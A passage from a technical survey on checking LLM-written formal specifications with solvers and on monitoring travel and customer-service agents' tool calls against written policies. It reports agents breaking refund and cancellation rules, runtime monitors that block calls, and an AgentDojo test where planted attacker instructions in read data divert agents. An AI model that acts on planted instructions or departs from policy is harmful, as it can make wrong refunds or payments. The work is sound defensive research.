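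Translations can also agree from the start and all be wrong. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 500 hard logic problems three times each, and the three answers differed on only 7 problems. A single translation gave the right answer 77.2% of the time. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three would have raised this only to 78.0%, which means all three were wrong on 110 problems. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened on about six (0.228³ × 500). The model evidently misread the same sentences in the same way each time, so a vote among its translations could correct very little.

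*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses such a vote to check a model's answer against a given text. It splits the answer into single claims and translates each one three times. It accepts a formula if at least two of the three translations are equivalent, which filters out random slips but misses misreadings that the translations share. It sends claims too vague for logic to a panel of language models. If the claims conflict with the text or with one another, the model receives the unsatisfiable cores and minimal correction sets, which identify claims to revise. With gpt-oss-120b, the full system improved results by an average of 18.7% over answering once.

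When VERGE assigns low confidence to a formula, the language model can correct it only if the new formula implies the old one, so a correction can add conditions but not remove them. This would let the model restore a forgotten noon limit, and it would prevent the loosening that produces fabricated feasibility. It would also stop the model from deleting an invented four-star rule, which is the right repair.

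A second translation is more useful if it is produced differently from the first. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning twice, once directly and once from a stricter restatement that spells out hidden assumptions. If the two encodings differ widely, the system attributes the error to the translation rather than the reasoning. However, a language model writes both encodings, so they can still contain the same mistake.

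### Translating back into plain language

Another way to find translation errors is a round trip. A model translates the request into a formula, translates the formula back into English without seeing the request, and then translates that English into a second formula. The solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* tests this on Texas traffic and wildlife rules.

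In the trip example, the first formula lacks C5. The restatement accurately describes that formula as "a non-stop flight, a museum visit and a total of at most $900". The second formula contains the same three constraints, so the check passes. The paper acknowledges this weakness. If the last two translations were perfect, even an incorrect first formula would always pass, because the later steps don't use the original request.

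Ambiguity can disappear in the same way. If the first formula includes both ends of "33 to 40°C", the restatement will probably contain the word "inclusive", and the second formula will match the first.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested the round trip by making one change to each of thousands of correct formulas, such as removing a negation or swapping "every" and "some". On two sets of logic problems, the round trip rejected only 22.0% and 16.0% of the altered formulas. On a third set, with longer sentences, it rejected 98.8% of them but also 99.1% of the correct ones, apparently because the models couldn't take such sentences through the round trip without introducing errors. The models had only about 4 to 7 billion parameters. With better models, the round trip would probably reject fewer correct formulas, but it might also reproduce wrong ones more faithfully.

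The round-trip check still has some value on the Texas rules because rules that are hard to translate tend to go wrong at several steps, so a failed round trip is a sign of difficulty. A separate language model compared each original rule with its restatement and found a serious difference 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed the round trip as among those that passed. About 16% of the passing rules still showed such a difference. In a small human check, 13 of 14 passing formulas were fully faithful, but so were 8 of 11 failing ones, which suggests that most failures were false alarms.

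The comparison between the original rule and its restatement is the one that could reveal an omission, because "arrive by noon" appears in the rule but not in the restatement. A solver can't make that comparison, so the researchers used a fairly small, general-purpose language model, which they describe as noisy.

When a round trip fails, a model also has to identify which step went wrong, and its answer can depend on the prompt. GPT-5.2 picked the first step for 84% of the failed traffic rules when told to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, and for 9% without that instruction.

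### Readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, checks a language model's formula without using another language model. It parses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists built by hand, and derives the logical readings that the grammar permits. "Every student read a book" has two, since the students may have read the same book or different ones. A solver then compares the formula with each reading. FOL-Proof certifies the formula if it is equivalent to any reading, and rejects it only if a complete search finds no match. It abstains if the search is incomplete or the sentence contains something it can't handle.

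On the altered formulas that defeated the round trips, FOL-Proof made no mistakes. Clark and Katz also used it as a filter for logic problems, where the system answers only if it has certified every sentence. They compared this with a policy that falls back on uncertified translations when necessary:

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified only:** share of all questions answered correctly | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
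| Accuracy on the questions answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| **With fallback:** share of all questions answered correctly | 79.0% | 92.8% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy on the questions answered | 88.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% |

The system can't answer a problem if even one sentence is uncertified, so the share of problems it can answer falls quickly as they get longer. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being certified, the system could answer only about 36% of 20-sentence problems (0.95²⁰).

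The certificate guarantees only that a formula matches some permitted reading. FOL-Proof accepted five formulas that treated "some A is not P" as "no A is P", which the grammar allows but few people would mean. If a traveller wrote that some hotels don't accept children, this reading would seriously distort the request by saying that no hotels do.

Feedback from the grammar can also guide repair. Among 500 rejected formulas, simply trying again up to three times fixed 4.8%, giving the model a short diagnosis fixed 22.8%, and showing it the closest permitted formulas fixed 62.6%. In the last case, the model mainly had to adopt a formula it had been shown.

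This works only on a limited range of English. Clark and Katz adapted the conversion rules to each benchmark, and many of the benchmark sentences come from templates. FOL-Proof would almost certainly abstain on a request like "Somewhere nice near the river, not too pricey." But its requirement that every sentence have a matching formula is useful for travel requests too. A program could number the wishes in a request and run the solver only when each one has a constraint, which would catch a forgotten C5 if the numbered list was complete.

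### Fixed checks and a strict rule for repairs

DRAGO, the repair system in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, replaces the model's opinion of its own work with checks that a conventional program carries out. Earlier sections described how it locates conflicts in unsatisfiable programs, but it also examines encodings that run. It has three types of check:

- **Format checks** test whether the encoding uses the supplied names correctly and contains the required parts.
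- **Solver tests** look for problems such as contradictory premises, a conclusion that the encoding neither proves nor refutes, or a goal that no sequence of actions can reach.
- **Comparisons with the text** use simple fixed rules. For example, if the problem mentions five robots and the encoding declares four, the program reports a mismatch. "Either A or B, but not both" should produce an exclusive "or".

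The model receives the findings and proposes a rewrite. The filter mentioned earlier accepts the rewrite only if it runs and has fewer serious findings. Other rules guard against cheating. For example, a planning repair is rejected if it removes part of the goal. The researchers wrote one set of checks for each formal language using separate development problems, then left the checks unchanged.

They tested the system on five benchmarks with four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B. In the self-review method, the model criticised its own encoding and then rewrote it. The scores for Sonnet show the pattern:

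| Benchmark | One translation | Self-review | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 85.0% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| ProverQA-hard (logic) | 77.2% | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Text2Zinc (constraints) | 40.4% | 52.0% | 57.1% |
| CP-Bench (constraints) | 61.6% | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Planetarium (planning) | 79.7% | 70.3% | 80.3% |

Across all models and benchmarks, DRAGO scored an average of 12.9 percentage points higher than a single translation and 8.7 higher than self-review. It also broke 1.3% of the encodings that were initially correct, compared with 11.8% for self-review. A model asked to find faults usually reports some even when there are none, and on the logic problems self-review criticised 90.6% of the correct encodings.

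DRAGO's checks also raise many false alarms. On the logic problems, they flagged 95.3% of the wrong encodings but also 42.6% of the correct ones. Correct encodings were far more common, so the checks flagged roughly 1,700 correct encodings and 1,000 wrong ones. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the checks flag any conclusion the encoding leaves undecided, and "uncertain" was the right answer to about 35% of these problems. The rule for accepting rewrites limited the harm by rejecting 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

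In the figures for logic and constraint problems, an encoding counted as correct if it led to the right answer, so it could still misstate something the question didn't test. Only the planning benchmark compared the meaning of the whole encoding with a reference.

According to the researchers, the errors the solver misses are mainly omissions. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth. The encoding stated that each of the six types is a wild turkey, but not that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six. Each formula matched its sentence, but together they allowed a seventh type, so the system answered "uncertain". A fixed check cannot distinguish this from a problem whose text leaves the question open. In one run with Qwen on ProverQA-hard, 73 of 219 undecided verdicts should have been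 "true" or "false".

In the turkey problem, the missing rule only makes the system too cautious, but in planning, a similar gap can produce a bad plan. If the SAT version of the trip left out the clause (N or O), which requires the traveller to take at least one of the two flights, the solver could return a plan that meets the budget but includes a hotel and no flight.

### When the reference answer is wrong

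The DRAGO researchers also found errors in the Planetarium benchmark itself. Haiku and Sonnet had done surprisingly badly on its floor-tile problems, in which robots paint a grid, so the researchers read every failed case. Exactly half of the floor-tile problems, 3,086 of 6,172, contradicted their reference answers.

A faulty text template caused two mistakes in the problem descriptions. It gave a robot's name instead of its starting tile, as in "The robot is at tile robot1". It also reversed the descriptions of neighbouring tiles, so "above" and "right of" pointed the wrong way. The models translated the faulty text accurately but received no credit.

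All four models scored zero on the 58 affected problems in the test sample. After the researchers corrected the text, Haiku got 52 of them right and Sonnet 49. The faulty problems capped the possible score on Planetarium at 80.7%, so Sonnet's 80.3% was close to the maximum. Nobody had noticed the errors because one program generated the problems and another scored them.

A reference formula can also be too narrow. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in a collection had more than one legitimate reading, so scoring against a single reference will count some good translations as wrong. Some error rates in this field are therefore probably too high, and a system trained to match such references could learn the mistakes in them.

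### What the traveller can check

Showing the traveller a plain-English restatement of the formula can reveal an omission that no solver test would find, such as a missing "arriving by noon" constraint, because the traveller knows whether it mattered. The restatement has to come from the formula alone, since a model that also sees the request may copy "arriving by noon" from it and hide the omission. A fixed template avoids this risk, though it may produce stiff English.

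The wording should also mention what the encoding leaves open. "A non-stop flight, a museum visit and at most $900" is accurate, but a reader can easily overlook missing constraints. Adding "any arrival time, any hotel" makes them visible. For borderline cases, the solver can supply an example to ask about. If two translations differ on whether "by noon" includes 12:00, the program can ask whether a flight that lands exactly at noon is acceptable, which is much easier to answer than a question about `<` and `<=`.

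Reviewers will miss errors too, especially in a list of 40 constraints. A restatement of the wishes won't reveal that a baggage fee is missing from the cost equation unless it lists what the total includes. We have little evidence on how well ordinary users catch such errors. The only reviewer in the human check of the Texas rules was one of the researchers, who had training in formal methods and compared the rules directly with the formulas.

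Most travellers would probably rather check the finished itinerary. In the opening example, it shows a 14:00 arrival, and a traveller who wanted to arrive by noon may well notice. But this check reveals a missing constraint only when the plan happens to violate it. If the first itinerary had an 11:00 arrival, the traveller would have no reason to suspect that the noon limit was missing.

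## How are an agent's planned actions checked against written policies?

Some travel assistants make and cancel bookings as well as planning itineraries. A traveller can review an itinerary before paying, but a mistaken refund or cancellation can be hard to undo. These assistants, usually called agents, act through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function such as `refund` with arguments such as a booking number and an amount. A company's policy document usually sets the limits on these calls, so the constraints include the airline's as well as the traveller's.

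Putting the policy in the model's instructions helps but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an airline's policy in its instructions and ran at a low reasoning setting. It broke at least one rule in 9 of 50 customer-service tasks.

### From a sentence to a solver query

Suppose the policy says that the agent may refund a booking only within 24 hours of when the customer made it. The booking time isn't an argument of `refund`, and a model that supplied the time itself could get it wrong. The formula therefore takes the time from the result of an earlier lookup:

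```
for every call r to refund,
there is an earlier call g to get_booking such that
    g.id = r.id   and   r.time - g.booked_at <= 24
```

The first condition compares the arguments of the two calls, and the second compares the time of the refund with the booking time that the lookup returned. If the agent never looked up the booking, no suitable g exists, so the rule forbids the refund even for a booking made an hour ago. Each call has a position in a sequence, as in the time-step encodings for planning.

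Suppose the traveller booked the $760 trip on Monday at 09:00 and asks for a refund on Tuesday at 11:00, which is 26 hours later. A program can test the refund just before it happens, using the two times in the log of calls. It can also test the agent's plan before any call, when it doesn't know either time. Here the plan is to look up the booking and pay the refund if today's date is at most one day after the booking date:

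```python
from z3 import *
booked, now = Ints("booked now")        # hours since Monday 00:00

call = Solver()                         # just before the refund
call.add(booked == 9, now == 35)        # times from the log
call.add(now - booked <= 24)            # the rule holds
print(call.check())                     # unsat: block the refund

plan = Solver()                         # before the plan starts
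plan.add(0 <= booked, booked <= now)    # any possible times
plan.add(now / 24 - booked / 24 <= 1)   # the plan's test of the dates
plan.add(Not(now - booked <= 24))       # the rule is broken
print(plan.check())                     # sat: the plan is unsafe
```

The first query tests known times against the rule, so `unsat` means that the refund would break it. The second searches for a counterexample, so `sat` means that the plan is faulty. Monday 09:00 and Tuesday 11:00 are one counterexample, because the dates are a day apart but 26 hours have passed. If the plan compared hours instead of dates, the second query would return `unsat`, proving that the plan never pays a late refund.

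In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, the airline allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the passenger has insurance. He et al. join these four conditions with "or" and add a separate rule that the passenger must not have flown any part of the trip.

### Before the plan starts or at each call

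Checking the whole plan covers every path through it, whatever the lookups return. It can also prove that a required later step is always included, for example that a confirmation is sent after the refund on every path that has one. The proof relies on a description of what each tool does and applies only if the agent follows the plan.

A check at each call uses the actual results and works even if the agent departs from its plan. But it can't guarantee that the agent will take a required step later, and it may come too late. Suppose the traveller wants to cancel the trip only if both the flight and the hotel are refundable. If the agent cancels the hotel first and the check then blocks the flight refund, the traveller has a flight and nowhere to stay. A plan could look up both bookings before cancelling either.

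Soteria, a system from He and colleagues, combines the two. The model writes its plan as a kind of flowchart, in which each step makes at most one call and the results determine the next step. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, then checks that every call has acceptable arguments, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model gets a diagnosis identifying the failed rule and can retry up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified one.

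During execution, a monitor compares each proposed call with the log. The values are known, so it doesn't need a solver. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown, the monitor blocks the call and returns the rule with an instruction to make that check first. The model also receives the remaining steps of its plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and computer tasks. Soteria broke no rules, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative in each case. On Toolathlon the figures were only 18.6% and 11.6%.

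The perfect compliance is less impressive than it sounds because the same formulas guided the system and scored it, as with VERIMED. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Their test of the separate parts, on the airline tasks, shows how much depended on the monitor:

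| Version of Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini: completed without a violation | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: completed without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

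Verifying the plan made little difference by itself, mainly because the agent could still depart from it. The plan may help once there is a monitor. AgentSpec, an earlier system that monitors calls without a verified plan, completed 50% of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini. But over five runs of the GPT-5.4-mini comparison, with Soteria limited to three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

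Some of the plan's benefit comes from giving the model its next step. Without a plan, Opus made a change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and it often transferred the customer to a human after finding all the information it needed. Planning costs more, about $0.80 per airline task with Opus versus $0.32 without any checks.

### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that runs Z3 at every call. A developer writes rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the user, and that user must own the order". Agent-C combines the rules, the log and the proposed call in one formula, and Z3 checks whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules.

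The search for a continuation matters for rules about what an agent must do later, such as closing every file it opens. Opening a file is acceptable under this rule because a later call could close it. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, Agent-C adds an end marker to the log, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Agent-C can then refuse to count the task as safely finished, but it can't make the model close the file.

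Agent-C discards a rejected call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the rejected call, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again. In the published algorithm, the model receives an error message with possible reasons only after it has used up its attempts, so it may have to find an acceptable call without being told which rule it broke.

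The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench:

| Model and tasks | No violation: without → with Agent-C | Completed without a violation: without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

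The weaker model gained much more. Preventing Sonnet's violations barely increased the number of airline tasks it completed, so it still failed most of the tasks on which it had broken a rule. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C also raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Compiling the policy document

Writing the rules by hand is slow, but rules translated automatically from a policy can make the agent useless. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives an example from a shop's policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. A language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users.

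NOMOS limits the model, Gemma 4 26B, to a list of conditions that a person has prepared and the software can test, such as "the ticket is basic economy". The model matches each policy clause to a condition, and the software keeps the matches that win a majority over five attempts. Each rule blocks certain tools either while its condition holds or until it does.

A conventional program then compares each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repairs the authentication rule by removing the two authentication tools from the list of blocked tools. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail had a structural defect. After repairs, rejections and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

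The finished rules run in microseconds without a solver or a language model. When a rule blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with its name and the original policy clause, so the agent can revise its plan.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which is a better test than scoring a system with the rules it enforces. With Gemma as the agent on τ²-bench, NOMOS reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for retail. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that NOMOS had failed to compile.

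These figures depend on how Yu and colleagues read the policy's rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. They required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the original violation rates drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears.

The handwritten rules also shared an error with the compiled ones. The policy bars the agent from modifying basic economy flights but lets it change the cabin on the same flights. Both kinds of change use the same tool, and both sets of rules blocked it completely. Comparing the two sets could not reveal this error. The researchers found it after another language model reviewed the blocked calls and they checked its objections against the transcripts.

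### Comparing two descriptions of a procedure

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use a solver to find mistakes in such translations. Their system doesn't control an agent but writes tests for agents from a procedure manual. For each task, GPT-5.4 separately produces two descriptions:

- a list of checks on the log, such as "the agent must not create a purchase order";
- a model of the procedure, which states when each tool may run and what it changes.

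Suppose the manual says that staff must take a monitor from the warehouse if one is in stock, and order a new one only if none is. If the checks omit the ban on purchase orders, Z3 can find a sequence of calls that passes every check but orders a monitor when one is in stock, which the procedure model forbids. The system then searches for sequences that the procedure model allows but a single check rejects, which may reveal that the check is too strict.

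A conflict doesn't show which description is wrong, so a language model judges that from the manual and proposes a small edit. The solver then runs again, for up to five rounds. This is similar to the tests of faithful translation in the previous section, but the two descriptions here have different forms, so the same mistake is perhaps less likely to appear in both.

The system generated 703 test cases from six manuals, the longest with 16,644 words. After the automatic checks and a human review, 285 remained. Anand and colleagues found no case in which both descriptions contained the same invented rule. But GPT-5.4 wrote both descriptions, so both could still contain the same misreading. The solver also examined only sequences of up to 16 calls.

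Anand and colleagues then ran six models on these tests. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a missing call, either one that was required or one that an ordering rule depended on. A monitor that examines each call can catch a skipped step when a later call depends on it, as with the booking lookup before a refund. If no later call depends on the step, only a check of the whole plan or the finished log can find the omission.

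### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a related check for text through Bedrock, its service for building applications with AI models. A language model helps translate a company's policy into rules in SMT-LIB, the standard solver language, and the product then compares written answers with those rules. It became generally available in August 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

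Suppose a customer says they booked 26 hours ago and the assistant promises a refund. Under the 24-hour rule, the result should be "invalid". If the customer doesn't say when they booked, the result should be "satisfiable", which AWS uses for an answer that could be true or false depending on the assumptions.

Two other results prevent misleading verdicts. The product returns "impossible" if the premises are faulty or the policy conflicts with itself, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*. A simpler check could confirm any answer in these cases, because anything follows logically from a contradiction. The developer also sets a minimum confidence for the translation into logic. Text below that level gets "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

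AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" but doesn't explain what the figure measures. "Up to" suggests a best result rather than an average. The figure could also cover only the cases where the product gave a verdict, just as FOL-Proof's 100% accuracy covers only the questions it answered. Without the test questions and the number of undecided cases, a company can't use the 99% figure to estimate how many wrong answers will get through.

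A second figure from Amazon measures an agent's accuracy without a solver checking its answers. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) reports that the agent answered 94.7% of a set of finance questions correctly. Its prompt included rules generated with the product, but the agent also had document search and a calculator, and the rules added only 4.3 percentage points.

### Wrong blocks and missed violations

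When a check can't reach a definite answer, the software still has to allow or block the call. Suppose a wrong refund costs the company $760 and passing a valid request to a human costs $10. If p is the probability that the refund breaks the policy, blocking it is cheaper when

760 × p > 10 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 1.3%. For a refund, it makes sense to block the call if any doubt remains. Looking up a public flight timetable can do little harm, so the software should normally allow it.

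Agent-C blocks a call unless Z3 returns "satisfiable", so a solver timeout can block a permitted call but cannot let a violation through. In NOMOS, the form of the rule determines whether missing information blocks a call. "Block until the customer has confirmed" blocks the call if the confirmation is missing from the log, while "block if the ticket is basic economy" allows the call if the ticket type is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for confirmations and permissions.

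They also measured how much legitimate work their rules prevented, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data that an agent reads contains planted instructions from an attacker. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each type of work and compiled it with NOMOS:

| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded: without → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed: without → with rules |
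|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Most of the lost work came from rules that let the agent act only on people, accounts or files that the user had named. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the rules block the payment. Messaging tasks were affected most because they often require the agent to find the recipient by reading.

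Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 contained planted instructions, then for every 1,000 tasks the office rules would prevent about 0.07 successful attacks and lose about 225 ordinary tasks, or roughly 3,000 lost tasks for each attack prevented. The banking rules would lose about 180 tasks for each attack prevented, and a diverted payment is likely to cost far more than passing that many requests to a human.

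A company can estimate how often its rules will wrongly block a call before it turns them on. NOMOS replays the rules over recorded conversations and counts how often they would have blocked a call in a task that the agent completed successfully. For example, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model compiled this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

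## Is the solver still worth its cost when models reason well?

A solver takes extra time and needs a translation that can go wrong, so it has to do better than asking the model for a plan directly. This has become much harder. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, about things like clinic appointments, ferry journeys and sharing out relief rice. Each problem stated its rules and priorities in full. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the single best plan or correctly reported that no plan exists. GPT-6.1 Sol, answering directly at a low reasoning setting, got 98.7% right. It recognised 255 of the 256 impossible problems, which included near misses such as one that needed 187 units when only 186 were available. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the solver route in Sarkar's experiment with Gemma, described earlier.

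Large schedules are harder. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models, without any tools, on scheduling projects, machines, nurses and university courses. The best, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of the 1,132 problems, and the next best for 29.5%. On the hardest group of projects, GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for only 4%. Doing the activities in these projects one at a time in a permitted order normally works, but GPT-5.5 probably ran some in parallel to finish sooner and then failed to track the shared resources. Newer models may well do better, and the default settings may have limited how much some of the 13 could reason.

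In travel planning, by contrast, the weak point is needs that the request implies but doesn't state. The best of the 15 language-model agents tested in *TREK* (2026) met such needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but met every other type of requirement at least 86.7% of the time. Unstated needs accounted for most of its failures. It produced a fully acceptable itinerary for 46.2% of the tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. A solver can't help with an unstated need unless someone first writes it into the encoding.

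Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, object that solvers need precise and complete constraints, which language models often extract inaccurately, and that users may have to revise a request several times before it has a solution. In their alternative, a language model plans transport, hotels, meals and sights separately, while a program checks shared limits such as the budget and records combinations that failed. They report a 6.67% improvement over earlier methods on TravelPlanner. But the search stops after a fixed number of rounds, so it can't prove that a request is impossible.

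Suppose a model understands a request with probability r. If it does, it finds a valid plan by itself with probability f, or writes a correct encoding with probability w. The model alone then succeeds with probability r × f, and the solver route, if the solver never times out, with probability r × w, so the solver improves accuracy only if w is greater than f. For the three-night trip, with four combinations to compare, f is close to 1 for any current model, so a solver can add almost nothing. A roster for 40 nurses is much harder to solve by reasoning, but it also takes more constraints to write down, so both f and w fall.

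### The same models with and without a formula

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* compared planning directly with writing a program for a solver, using six models on calendars, trips, meetings with friends and logic puzzles. Planning directly did better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task according to the abstract, or 16 according to the detailed breakdown. Most of the programs' semantic errors were misstated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time, which no solver can detect. However, writing a program usually took fewer reasoning tokens than planning directly.

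*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tested what happens when a user adds one sentence to a familiar planning problem. In the blocks world, for example, the sentence might require the model to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. The model either wrote the plan itself, wrote PDDL for a planner, or wrote a Z3 program. For the last two, it could write the whole encoding afresh with the new constraint, or first write it without the constraint and then edit it. Each figure below is the share of 100 problems solved, before and after the extra sentence:

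| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct plan | 98% → 59% | 92% → 48% |
| PDDL, written afresh | 97% → 60% | 65% → 39% |
| PDDL, edited | 97% → 74% | 66% → 37% |
| Z3, written afresh | 42% → 24% | 4% → 2% |
| Z3, edited | 43% → 22% | 6% → 6% |

Editing helped Gemini in PDDL but not in Z3. It raised Gemini's PDDL score with constraints from 29% to 43% on a version with 50 blocks, and from 31% to 55% on a version with meaningless names for the blocks and actions. In the table, DeepSeek gained nothing from editing PDDL. When the models could also use error messages to repair their Z3 programs, DeepSeek scored 31% by editing and 18% by writing from scratch, while Gemini scored 26% by editing and 31% by writing from scratch. Editing is therefore a reasonable default for a strong model working in PDDL, but not in general.

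PDDL has a standard way to describe actions, and the planner handles time steps and unchanged facts automatically. In Z3, the model had to write all of that itself, including the frame axioms described earlier, so the low Z3 scores don't mean that SMT solvers are bad at these problems.

The strongest result in favour of formalising came from the problems with meaningless names. Without an extra constraint, DeepSeek solved 33% of them directly and 99–100% by writing PDDL, which suggests that direct planning relied partly on familiar wording. Whether formalising was more robust to larger problems depended on the model, although the paper describes it as more robust overall. With 50 blocks and no extra constraint, Gemini scored 97% directly and 72% with PDDL, while DeepSeek scored 68% directly and 29% with PDDL. DeepSeek-R1, an older model, did slightly better with PDDL (48%) than directly (44%).

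A more recent comparison appears to favour formalising, but it is weak evidence for the value of the planner. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write PDDL and paired it with a planner. It scored 78.0% on package delivery, while the best model planning directly, DeepSeek-R1, scored 56.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 42.3%. However, the paper's score for the PDDL route leaves out files with syntax errors and counts a success whenever the planner finds a plan for what the model wrote, even if the model misstated the task. The trained model had also practised on the same kind of delivery problem, so the planner may not explain the 21-point gap.

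### What happens as constraints accumulate?

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, built a generator that adds constraints to planning problems while keeping them solvable. In one example, a locked door and two other rules lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. The models had to find a shortest plan. In the blocks world, OpenAI's o3 succeeded this often:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
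|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs. The generator chooses constraints that make the shortest plan longer, and long plans are hard to find even without extra rules, so the decline isn't due to the number of constraints alone. The benchmark's conventional planning software had already found a shortest plan for every problem, but it worked from formal descriptions. The test therefore doesn't show whether o3 would have done better by writing such a description and calling a planner.

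Accuracy also falls as the number of constraints grows when models write programs to solve the problems. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, the Python programs solved less than half as many problems with the most constraints as with the fewest, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

The o3 figures are from 2025, and current models can handle far more. In the tests by Masud and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on solvable problems still fell from 96.0% to 69.0% as difficulty rose, but GPT-6.1 Sol made only 13 errors on the whole set. Even if all 13 were among the 400 hard problems, which each have more than 20 relevant constraints and facts, it solved about 97% of them. It might still fail on larger problems, but this benchmark is now too easy to show at what size.

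### When the model decides whether to use a solver

Many current models work as agents that write and run code, so a model that works without a solver isn't necessarily working by reasoning alone. In one puzzle in *Codoku* (2026), agents with access to SMT solvers had to fill the gaps in a program so that it returned given values. Claude Opus 5 solved the puzzle in about 36 minutes without using one, relying on algebra, its own search scripts and a program that finds prime factors. Four other models ran out of time after an hour. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tests Claude agents on factory scheduling. The agents write their own search programs and have Google's OR-Tools solver in their containers only if they install it.

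Training can also make the comparison less clear. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains models on logic problems with a prompt that requires them to call a particular solver, but its evaluation prompt doesn't mention one. A test of what a solver contributes needs to record whether the model called one and whether the answer came from that call.

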